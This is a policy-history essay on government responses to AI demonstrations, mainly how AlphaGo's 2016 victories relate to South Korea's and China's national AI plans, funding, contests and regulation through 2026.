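In the American cases, the clearest difference between the Earth Simulator and the rest is that it posed a threat from abroad. Sputnik and the Fifth Generation project also came from foreign governments and alarmed Americans. Foreign ownership may also help explain why AlphaGo had more effect in Asia than Deep Blue had in the United States, although both were company programs that beat a champion at a board game. A response may require a proposal and a capable official, but these are not enough, since both were present in 1997.

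A foreign threat does not guarantee a large response either. Japan's memory-chip project of the 1970s took sales from American firms, yet it prompted less imitation than the Fifth Generation project. Whether a foreign machine counts as a threat also depends partly on how officials present it. American scientists were planning to use the Earth Simulator, which modelled the climate, but the U.S. Department of Energy warned in *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation* that the United States had "lost the lead in climate science research". Knowing that funding followed makes it easy to classify the machine as a threat in hindsight.

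The American response also has a simpler explanation. The government was the main buyer of the most powerful supercomputers, which it needed for designing weapons, breaking codes and forecasting the weather. A better machine was immediately relevant to agencies that already had budgets to buy one, while no agency needed to win at chess or *Jeopardy!*.

These cases are too few to decide between the explanations. Counting Sputnik and the Fifth Generation project, there are six events, and the United States responded to three of them if AlexNet counts as having no response. There are twenty ways to choose three events from six, so an irrelevant feature present in three events at random has a 5 percent chance of matching the three responses exactly. With four such features, the chance that at least one matches is about 19 percent. Without AlexNet, there are ten ways to choose three events from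 five, so the chance rises to 10 percent for one feature and about 34 percent for at least one of four.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because these events are not a random sample. People remember the Earth Simulator partly because Dongarra compared it to Sputnik. A better test would list demonstrations without regard to what followed, then have people classify each demonstration's features before learning how governments responded.

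## AlphaGo and South Korea's AI programme, 2016 to 2026

### Five games in Seoul

Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played five games of Go at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won all but the fourth.

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points. A player usually has a couple of hundred legal moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. The first, which DeepMind trained on expert games and then improved by having the program play itself, identified promising moves. The second estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo used both to look ahead along the likeliest lines of play, and chose the move that performed best in this search.

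Until 2015 the best Go programs played only at a good amateur level, and Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites Elon Musk's remark that experts thought victory over a top professional was ten years away. A month before the match with Lee Sedol, Kim, Ahn and Choo (2016), in *AlphaGo의 인공지능*, a report from South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, explained that Go had seemed too hard for computers because it has too many possible moves to search and it is hard to judge who is ahead. But they warned that the prediction might soon prove wrong, because AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Lee recalled in *8 years later* that he had taken the match for a casual experiment and expected to win easily.

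Go, or baduk, is a source of national pride in South Korea, and the defeat caused gloom as well as amazement. The South China Morning Post quoted one headline about the "horrifying evolution" of artificial intelligence. Jeong Ahram, the Go correspondent of the newspaper *JoongAng Ilbo*, said after one game that many people had drunk alcohol that night. The paper's editorial of 16 March, translated in Korea JoongAng Daily as *The AlphaGo shock*, blamed the country's dependence on hardware such as memory chips and its prejudice against computer games. It called for a long-term, comprehensive plan, and the government announced one the next day.

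### The plan of 17 March and its drafts

The government promised 1 trillion won, about $840 million, for research over five years. Large companies would found an institute near Seoul, and the state would pay for its main projects. The science ministry called the institute a "pivot" for the country's AI research. President Park Geun-hye also set up a council of 20 officials and industry experts to coordinate research policy, according to GovInsider. *Nature* reported that month that Park called the country ironically lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

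Much of this was in preparation before the first game. In August 2015 ETRI, the state-funded institute behind the Exobrain project, began a study of how to make South Korea more competitive in AI. Its report, *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안* (Oh, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), went to the president's science advisory council that December. One contributor, Kim Byoung-un, submitted his own paper, *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언* (Kim, 2016), to a journal on 15 February 2016. It called for better coordination, long-term basic research, help with commercialisation, legal changes and more training. ETRI could expect a share of any new money. Exobrain alone was due to receive 80 billion won from the government and 27 billion from companies over ten years, according to Science Times' *사람과 의사소통하는 인공지능 컴퓨터 개발 착수* (2013).

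The institute was probably planned before the match too. On 15 March, two days before the government's announcement, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the ministry had decided to "speed up" its work on AI. It would support an institute of private organisations, to open by the middle of the year. That was only six days after the first game, very little time to design an institute and persuade some of the country's largest companies to pay for it. Seven of them, including Samsung Electronics, Hyundai Motor and Naver, eventually put in 3 billion won each.

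The trade ministry moved even faster, announcing on 14 March, before the last game, that it would raise its yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion to 20 billion won and set up a task force on industrial uses of AI.

### How much of the trillion won was new

The best estimate comes from Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state agency that evaluates research spending. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of investment priorities written later in 2016, he projected the government's existing AI budget for that year forward to 2020.

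| Spending in 2016–20 | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Brain science and engineering | 254 |
| Machine learning | 19 |
| Other core AI methods, such as reasoning and vision | 273 |
| Brain-like chips and combined fields | 79 |
| Computing, big data and sensors | 56 |
| Unclassified | 63 |
| Total already expected | 744 |
| Left over for new spending | 256 |
| Announced total | 1,000 |

About a quarter of the pledge was therefore new money, which would have raised planned spending by roughly a third. These figures are based on a projection that spending would have grown by about 5 percent a year without the match. If spending had stayed at the 2016 level of 135 billion won, the new money would come to 324 billion won.

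The AI category was also broad, so a ministry announcing a trillion won for AI could count both machine learning and brain science. In 2016, machine learning, the approach behind AlphaGo, received 2.9 billion won, about 2 percent of the total, while brain science received 47.6 billion.

In August the new council chose AI as one of its national strategic projects and announced 768 billion won for it. It is unclear how much of that was already part of the original trillion won.

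### Objections from researchers

Lee Dong-wook described fierce competition for the money among ministries and companies, some of which were relabelling existing projects as AI. The experts he consulted wanted more long-term support for basic research and for people with doctorates, and advised against crash courses and new professional certificates. Lee Min-hwa, a professor at the science and technology university KAIST, had told ETNews before the announcement that challenge projects using open-source software would do more good than large state-led developments. He thought it more urgent to change the rules on data and cloud computing.

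Im Il, a professor of information systems at Yonsei University, said in Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* that government "can support and facilitate innovation, but it cannot lead it".

The charge that the plan favoured industry applies more to the new institute than to the older budget. In 2016 nearly 88 percent of the money for research projects went to basic research or the development of fundamental techniques. Large companies owned the institute and could have paid for its core projects themselves, but the state was to finance them.

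### From AlphaGo to the "fourth industrial revolution"

The institute opened in October 2016, a few months late, according to slides from the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi). In December parliament impeached Park over a corruption scandal. Later that month the ministries published the broader plan for society that they had promised in the spring. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* had described the plan as covering the effects of automation as well as its technology.

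*A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* (Sung and Hwang, 2017) noted that the title of the December plan referred to the "fourth industrial revolution". The World Economic Forum had popularised this phrase, which covered robots and life sciences as well as AI, in January 2016, two months before the match. Korea Exposé reported that Park's government had planned to train 6,500 experts for the new industries and had put 20.2 billion won into joint AI projects with companies. A survey found that 90 percent of South Korean firms knew little or nothing about the fourth industrial revolution. Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, kept the slogan. His election rival Ahn Cheol-soo, who had founded a software company, criticised Moon's proposed committee on the subject as top-down control.

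The trillion won became hard to trace in the accounts as governments changed the programme's name and scope. Official comparisons suggest slow progress in these years. A state agency rated South Korean AI technology at 78 in 2017, with the United States at 100, according to the government's 2019 plan for data and AI, *데이터·AI경제 활성화 계획*. Jo and Bu's *One Day, Artificial Intelligence Approached... AI Innovation Trapped in Talent Shortage* puts the 2018 figure at 81.6, behind Europe, China and Japan. Two years is a short time to judge research. A shortage of skilled people also persisted, and SPRi estimated that the country would be nearly 10,000 AI software workers short by 2022.

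By 2019 the companies' institute had become the AI Research Institute, led by Kim Jin-hyung, a retired KAIST professor who had run SPRi. It did not become the centre of national AI research. In February 2026 the presidential AI strategy committee wrote that South Korean work on general-purpose AI was still scattered among small projects at state institutes, private laboratories and universities, with no long-term national structure. The committee recommended founding a "national superintelligence institute" by the end of the year.

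### The tenth anniversary

On 9 March 2026 Lee Sedol, now retired, returned to the Four Seasons to demonstrate a Go program for the start-up Enhans, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. On 17 March, ten years to the day after Park's government pledged a trillion won over five years, the science ministry said a state fund would invest 10 trillion won in AI in 2026 alone (Associated Press of Pakistan, *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*). One aim of the fund was to build a South Korean rival to the American chipmaker Nvidia. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the fund invests in companies, while the earlier plan paid for research.

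Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, visited South Korea in April for the first time since the match. He met President Lee Jae-myung, and DeepMind announced a partnership with the country the same day. The Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026) contrasted his meetings with Samsung, SK and Hyundai with his 2016 visit, which had centred on a game. The celebrations were mostly about new partnerships, with little said about what the 2016 plan had achieved. Lee Sedol was more sombre than the officials, warning at a business forum in July that AI would widen social gaps, as Jo (2026) reported in *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*.

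### The national plan for 2026 to 2028

The committee's proposal for a superintelligence institute is part of its *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028. The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Its goal is to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The science ministry is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train large models, by the end of 2028.

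The committee drafted the plan in three months, through about a hundred meetings, and set short deadlines. Ministries were to carry out 81 of the recommendations by the end of March 2026 and another 185 by the end of the year, together more than four fifths of the total. The plan's safeguards included a system for continuously checking the country's own AI models, due by the end of 2026, and a permanent facility for simulated attacks on public systems, due by mid-2027.

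The committee cited American and Chinese plans of July 2025 to explain why South Korea needed the plan. It compared American research programmes to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its summary does not mention AlphaGo. Taewon Kim, who directs AI policy research at a state agency, likewise began a timeline of the technology (Kim, 2025) in November 2022, when large language models became popular. The next date was January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Seoul's city government has called its own AI strategy a response to DeepSeek, according to Smart City Korea's *AI 산업 대전환 실행단계 진입* (2026).

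Some of the 2016 complaints have returned with the funding. Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?* reported that a one-year AI budget of nearly 10 trillion won included 14 projects exempt from the usual feasibility studies, and that several ministries were competing to do the same work.

### The contest to build a South Korean model

In June 2025 the government launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies and public bodies could adapt. The model was meant to achieve at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. As in 2016, much of the preparation preceded the launch. Two months earlier, in a paper on a proposed supplementary budget, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), the ministries had set aside 157.6 billion won to rent 2,000 GPUs for such a project.

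The science ministry had said it would drop one of the five teams after the first round, but on 15 January 2026 it dropped two: the cloud business of the internet company Naver, and NC AI, a game developer's subsidiary. Naver's elimination followed a dispute over its model's originality. The model used a component that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained, and critics said that a national model should be South Korean throughout. Naver regarded the component as a standard part. The ministry then invited new applicants to fill a fourth place, but Naver, NC AI and the messaging company Kakao all declined, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Industry critics complained that the ministry's criteria were inconsistent.

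The start-up Motif Technologies took the place, and a second dispute followed in August over its elimination. Its model had scored 47 on an international index of AI performance, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, yet all three advanced. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, as the Korea Times reporter Lee Gyu-lee (2026) wrote in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

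The weighting helps to explain the result. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to a ministry briefing reported in Ahn (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. If the ministry converted the index scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4 points, less than the 5-point gap between the best and worst user ratings. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and praised LG's model for reliability and risk management (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). A contest prompted by foreign progress thus gave some credit for reliability, but the ministry did not publish the scores that would show how much.

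By September the government was reviewing the whole contest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said it would continue alongside a separate effort to build frontier models, the most capable kind. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon replied that American and Chinese AI were already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

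The government now plans to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start the 4.7 trillion won frontier programme in March. Officials connect the new programme with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability from the American company Anthropic, and Bae cited cybersecurity threats as a reason for it. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, pointed out that the first contest had also been meant to produce a frontier model, and he asked the government to state its new aim clearly (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

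### The safety institute and the AI law

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute within ETRI in November 2024 to test models and study their risks. The institute came directly out of an international summit in Seoul that May, where ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI safety. It opened more than eight years after the government promised a research institute in the week of the AlphaGo match.

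Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which combined 19 bills, in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the contest's first round. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must also assess and reduce safety risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

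## AlphaGo and China's AI plan, 2016 to 2026

South Korea's government announced its AI spending two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. China's government published its plan sixteen months after that game, on 20 July 2017, when the State Council, the Chinese cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Less than two months earlier, in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, AlphaGo had won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. In the popular account, the defeats of Lee and Ke were China's "Sputnik moment" and led to the plan.

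### Where the claim comes from

Most versions of this account go back to one newspaper article and one book. Mozur (2017) covered the plan for the *New York Times* when it came out and spoke to two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. According to Quartz, the article did not name the professors, who said the Go defeats had played a role in the government's ambitions. The book is Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, wrote that more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 match and that the country caught "artificial-intelligence fever" overnight, but that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

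These witnesses were well placed but not neutral. The professors had helped to shape the plan, according to an August article carried by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). Lee was investing in the kind of start-ups whose boom he described.

Later writers mostly repeated these accounts. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) took the phrase from the *New York Times*, and an article from the Council on Foreign Relations states the claim as fact. The strongest version, from Harvard's Belfer Center, credits President Xi Jinping's reaction to the Go defeat and cites Lee's book, but the passage where Lee describes the matches and introduces the phrase does not mention Xi. The evidence for the claim is still the word of two anonymous advisers and an investor.

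Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, studied policy documents, news reports and AI projects in Shenzhen and Guiyang. She found that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar terms, although practice varied from place to place. That may help explain why the phrase "Sputnik moment" appealed to both an investor and government advisers.

Chinese reactions in March 2016 were mixed. After AlphaGo's first two wins, Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, said he was not surprised and compared them to Deep Blue's chess victory, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *AlphaGo's vitory over Lee Sedol, not surprising*. The day after the last game, the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2016) printed a commentary noting that AlphaGo seemed weaker in open, complicated positions. The writer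 thought people had a duty to set rules for such machines from then on.

Chinese authorities also blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, Axios reported. This limited the audience for a defeat that supposedly roused the nation, whereas Americans in 1957 could watch for Sputnik in the night sky and hear its signals on the radio.

### The plans that came first

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) repeats the Sputnik comparison but calls it a myth that Chinese AI planning started with the State Council's plan, and the dates largely support this. Ding argues that the plan formalised investments that ministries, cities and companies were already making, and clearly signalled that AI was now a national priority.

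| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, a strategy for upgrading industry, mentions "intelligent manufacturing" |
| July 2015 | Internet Plus, a strategy for spreading online technology, lists AI among 11 areas for action |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 research "megaprojects", none of them for AI as such |
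| 1 September 2016 | Experts meet to plan an AI project called AI 2.0 |
| October and December 2016 | The White House publishes three reports on AI |
| Late 2016 | A plan for strategic industries ranks AI sixth among 69 tasks |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes its plan on the 8th and publishes it on the 20th |

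The two strategies of 2015 predate both matches, according to the dates in DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019). In March 2015, also before the matches, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, urged the government to back a national AI project called "China Brain".

The three-year plan appeared two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, but its official text presents it as a way of carrying out the existing Internet Plus policy. It set goals for 2018, including an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. In spring 2016, an article in *Science & Technology Review* (2016) reported that ministries were hurrying to draft the plan. The article opened with AlphaGo, so the match may have sped up the drafting.

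AI 2.0 is the most important step because it supplied much of the later plan's research programme. It came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) records that the science ministry had commissioned the academy to draft a strategy for leading in AI by 2030 and that the academy convened its expert committee on 1 September 2016. The work must have started earlier, since the country's leaders had already approved the idea.

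If the academy began in 2015, AlphaGo cannot have been the origin of AI 2.0, whereas a start in April 2016 would fit the popular account well. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020) reports that some participants later wrote about the plan under the dates "2015–2030". That hints at the earlier start, but they may have been counting from Internet Plus.

The reasons that the proposal's leading advocate gave at the time are more informative. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former vice-president of the academy, set them out in an article of 2016. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, mentions AlphaGo as one of several breakthroughs that had raised expectations. He put more weight on changes in the world around AI, such as the spread of sensors and mobile phones, the growth of data and demand from cities and factories. He proposed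 research on five subjects:

- turning large amounts of data into knowledge
- combining the intelligence of crowds online
- combining text, images and sound
- joining human and machine intelligence
- autonomous vehicles and equipment

The experts had discussed essentially the same subjects on 1 September, and the State Council's plan contains all five, none of which is game-playing. Chinese scientists had been working on the third for years under the name "cross-media computing". In November 2017 Pan became head of the 27-member committee advising on the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Pan is a clear example of a policy entrepreneur because his proposal drew on existing Chinese research and he gained influence when the government adopted it.

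Pan also used Japan's Fifth Generation project, an earlier shock-driven case, as a warning. He counted it among the three great setbacks in the history of AI, and concluded that software and new ideas should lead such a programme, with hardware in support. He put the project's cost at $850 million, about twice the figure its own institute's accounts suggest.

The Ke Jie match can account for very little of China's AI plan. It took place three months after AI 2.0 became a megaproject, and the State Council finished the plan six weeks after the last game. Six weeks is too short a time to write a plan covering research, industry, law and defence and get the ministries to agree to it.

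Lee Sedol's defeat is a better candidate, but its effect was slower than the popular account suggests. Four months later, the government announced fifteen megaprojects on subjects such as neuroscience and quantum communication, and none was devoted to AI. Officials had probably settled most of that list before the match, but if the match had caused the immediate rethink that the two professors described, they could have added AI by July, as they did the following February. AlphaGo probably helped turn AI from an item in industrial plans into a national programme with its own name and money, though it did not supply the idea or most of the content.

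### The White House reports as a second trigger

Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology at CNAS, and Ding both point to another foreign event, the Obama White House's publication of three AI reports in late 2016. A report on the future of AI and a strategic plan for AI research came out in October, and a report on AI and the economy followed in December. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Kania said the reports received more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy, which "has not quite materialized since". Ding found that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu jumped after the Lee Sedol match and again after the reports, though search figures measure public curiosity and give little evidence of what ministers thought.

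The State Council's explanation of its 2017 plan is more consistent with a response to the reports than to a Go match. The plan's opening section, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that the major developed countries were issuing plans and strategies for it, but does not mention AlphaGo. Jiang, Xiong and Zhang's *我国人工智能如何实现战略突破* (2020), a Chinese comparison of Chinese and American documents, also describes the 2017 plan as following closely after the American one.

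The reports cannot have started AI 2.0, because the academy's experts were already meeting in September. AI 2.0 became a megaproject two months after the third report, and the reports may have contributed to that. If so, Chinese officials reacted to a document, and to a programme the United States had not decided to fund, much as American and British officials had reacted to Japan's plan in 1981.

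Domestic politics mattered too. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster attribute the plan to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. The plan linked AI to nearly every other major research programme and gave the ministry a new office to promote it. In the same work, Rogier Creemers writes that the plan was "not a moonshot", because it had no single clear goal. He compares it to a child's list for Santa Claus and thinks some phrases were there only to soothe officials whose agreement the drafters needed.

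### The Chinese military and AlphaGo

The clearest evidence that AlphaGo itself changed minds comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Military thinkers have long compared Go to war, so a program that could win at Go raised the possibility of one that could help command in war. In a 2017 article for Lawfare, Kania wrote that Lee Sedol's defeat "appears to have captured the PLA's imagination at the highest levels" and led the PLA to hold high-level seminars. Her article in The National Interest, *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, names the institutions of the academics involved, including the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University.

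In late 2016, with the army's support, a new institute began to study robots, unmanned systems and military brain science, according to Kania's essay for *The Strategy Bridge*. In September 2017 the National Defense University hosted a national forum on AI and war-gaming, where a program called Prophet 1.0 beat teams of human players seven to one, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. The format closely resembled that of the Go matches.

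But seminars and war games cost little, and the army had other reasons for its interest. Since 2014 the Pentagon had been pursuing what it called the third offset strategy, an effort to stay ahead of China and Russia through robotics and AI, and Chinese officers were studying it. AlphaGo gave them a vivid example, but they might have been interested in the subject without it.

### Targets and money

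The State Council set targets for three dates.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | In step with the most advanced countries | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies leading the world | The world's main centre of AI innovation |
| Output of the core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Output of related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
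| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety | More complete laws and norms |

One trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. Ding calculates that the 2020 target required the core industry to grow tenfold in three years. That is about 115 percent a year, whereas the later targets required only 20 to 22 percent. The industry ministry estimated that the core industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which would meet the final target five years early. But the line between core and related industries is vague, as Ding points out, and officials can meet a target partly by counting more companies.

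These are targets for what companies would produce, not budgets. The plan gave no total for public spending, so outsiders guessed. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated Chinese spending on AI at $12 billion in 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020.

Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a more careful estimate in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019). They used published budgets and grant programmes to estimate that the government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, including military research. They had only low to moderate confidence in that range, but were more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year. The megaproject that followed from AI 2.0 was small by comparison. The science ministry's first call for proposals,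 in October 2018, offered about 870 million yuan (roughly $125 million).

A single year's estimate cannot show how much of the money was new. Much of the rest came through state investment funds, and most of that system existed before the plan. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, report that officials set up an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and they argue that the plan redirected this system towards AI. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. The amounts announced are also much larger than the amounts invested. Ding found that such funds had put a little over $1 billion into Chinese start-ups, in AI and other fields, by early 2018.

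China's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American 38 percent. People often cite this rise as proof of a Chinese surge, but a few very large investments, many of them private, could have produced it without any general change in public spending. The research firm ABI, quoted in the Boston Global Forum article, traced the Chinese total of nearly $5 billion to only 19 deals, compared with 155 deals for $4.4 billion in the United States. The average deal was therefore worth about $260 million in China and about $28 million in the United States.

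Some Chinese economists and journalists thought the government was doing too much. In March 2019 Xu Chenggang, who directed a centre on AI and institutions at a Beijing business school, argued that the state should leave funding decisions to experts and investors. He said that universities rewarded researchers for how many papers they published, and that many Chinese AI papers had never been cited. Liu Yadong, the editor of the official *Science and Technology Daily*, wanted the government to set fair rules for competition instead of drawing up plans. South Korean researchers had made similar complaints in 2016.

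### From principles to rules

The plan was unusually explicit about risk for its time. The State Council wrote that AI might destroy jobs, violate privacy and unsettle international relations, and that the country must "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Creemers and colleagues called this recognition "uncommonly foresighted". But the Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure", and the State Council was thinking about the security of the state as well as of users. It also promised that AI would play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable by detecting public moods and acting on them early.

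For the first few years the government concentrated on growth. Singer and Sheehan call 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" and describe its regulation as minimal. Leaders did hear about the dangers in 2018, when Tan Tieniu, a deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, named AlphaGo as a product of long basic research and an example of a machine that can do one narrow task. Tan also listed the loss of control over safety among AI's possible social problems.

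In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight governance principles, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and a requirement that AI be safe and controllable. In 2021 the committee added ethical norms, under which people should be free to refuse an AI service or stop using it at any time. Neither document carried penalties.

The research programme paid some attention to reliability. In 2020 a call for proposals under the AI megaproject, *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, listed the weaknesses of existing neural networks, including poor robustness and decisions that nobody could explain. It requested new networks that could correct their own errors and perform ten times better on noisy data. It is unclear how much of the megaproject's money went to such work, so the call shows only that the planners had considered reliability.

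Binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content and had been marginal to AI policy in 2017. By 2020 app algorithms determined which news and videos hundreds of millions of people saw, and party leaders worried about losing control of what the public read. The agency's regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. It required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to "actively transmit positive energy", a demand too vague to enforce. In January 2023 a second regulation required labels on synthetic images, video and sound. Singer and Sheehan conclude that these rules put control of information ahead of the safety questions that Western researchers were starting to raise. The rules also gave officials a register of algorithms and practical experience of dealing with AI companies.

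The agency's next regulation became less cautious under competitive pressure. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the agency published draft rules on generative AI. They would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their systems' answers, which was practically impossible. After scholars publicly proposed changes and companies such as Baidu lobbied privately, the agency issued a much milder final version in July.

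Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they think the country is ahead and loosen it when they think it has fallen behind. The dates fit this pattern, but the economy was strong during the strict years and weak in 2023, so economic worries could account for much of the change. The softened clauses also dealt mainly with information, and a milder rule on truthfulness may have weakened the party's control somewhat without making any system more dangerous.

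From 2024 officials addressed a wider range of risks. A national standards committee published a safety framework in September 2024, and a second version a year later gave more attention to the misuse of AI for weapons and to people losing control of AI. In February 2025 several universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association began as a network of existing bodies. It represented China abroad and had no power to test a company's model before release.

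Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible sign and a mark hidden in the file. In December the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require companies to step in when users become dependent or distressed. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It mentioned AI for the first time, promising support for research, better ethical rules and better risk monitoring. The State Council had put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but the law was no longer there by 2025. The 2017 plan had called for initial laws and the ability to assess and control AI by 2025. China had met the goal of initial laws with separate regulations, but its ability to assess and control AI depended largely on companies' own tests.

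### How open Chinese research stayed

The State Council made "open-source and open" one of the plan's four basic principles. This suited China, which was behind in basic methods and whose engineers were already building on free software from Google and Facebook. The 2020 call for proposals applied this principle by requiring teams working on new neural networks to release their data, models and code. By then the science ministry had also named 15 "open innovation platforms", on which a leading company shares tools with others in its field.

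Chinese scientists continued to publish abroad. The publisher Elsevier counted 134,990 AI papers from China between 1998 and 2017 and 106,600 from the United States, though the American papers were still better on average. In 2020 researchers from 12 Chinese institutions described the national plan in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and many of them had worked on it. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, later released many of their best models for anyone to download.

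Openness had limits from the start. The plan called for civilian and military researchers to share their results, and the army did not publish what it did with them. In August 2020 the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports while the United States was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok. In spring 2023 the largest Chinese database of academic papers cut off much of its foreign access. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were reacting partly to American think tanks, including CSET, that had used Chinese public records to study military technology. The restrictions made it harder for Americans to check claims about China as those claims became more important to American policy.

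### The American reaction, 2017 to 2021

American defence officials had plans for AI before China published its own. The third offset strategy dated from 2014, and in April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. But the Chinese plan gave them a published rival programme with target dates. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017.

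In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which ran from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell computing to the government. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended doubling civilian federal spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, nearly four times CSET's upper estimate of total Chinese government spending on AI research in 2018. The commission also recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

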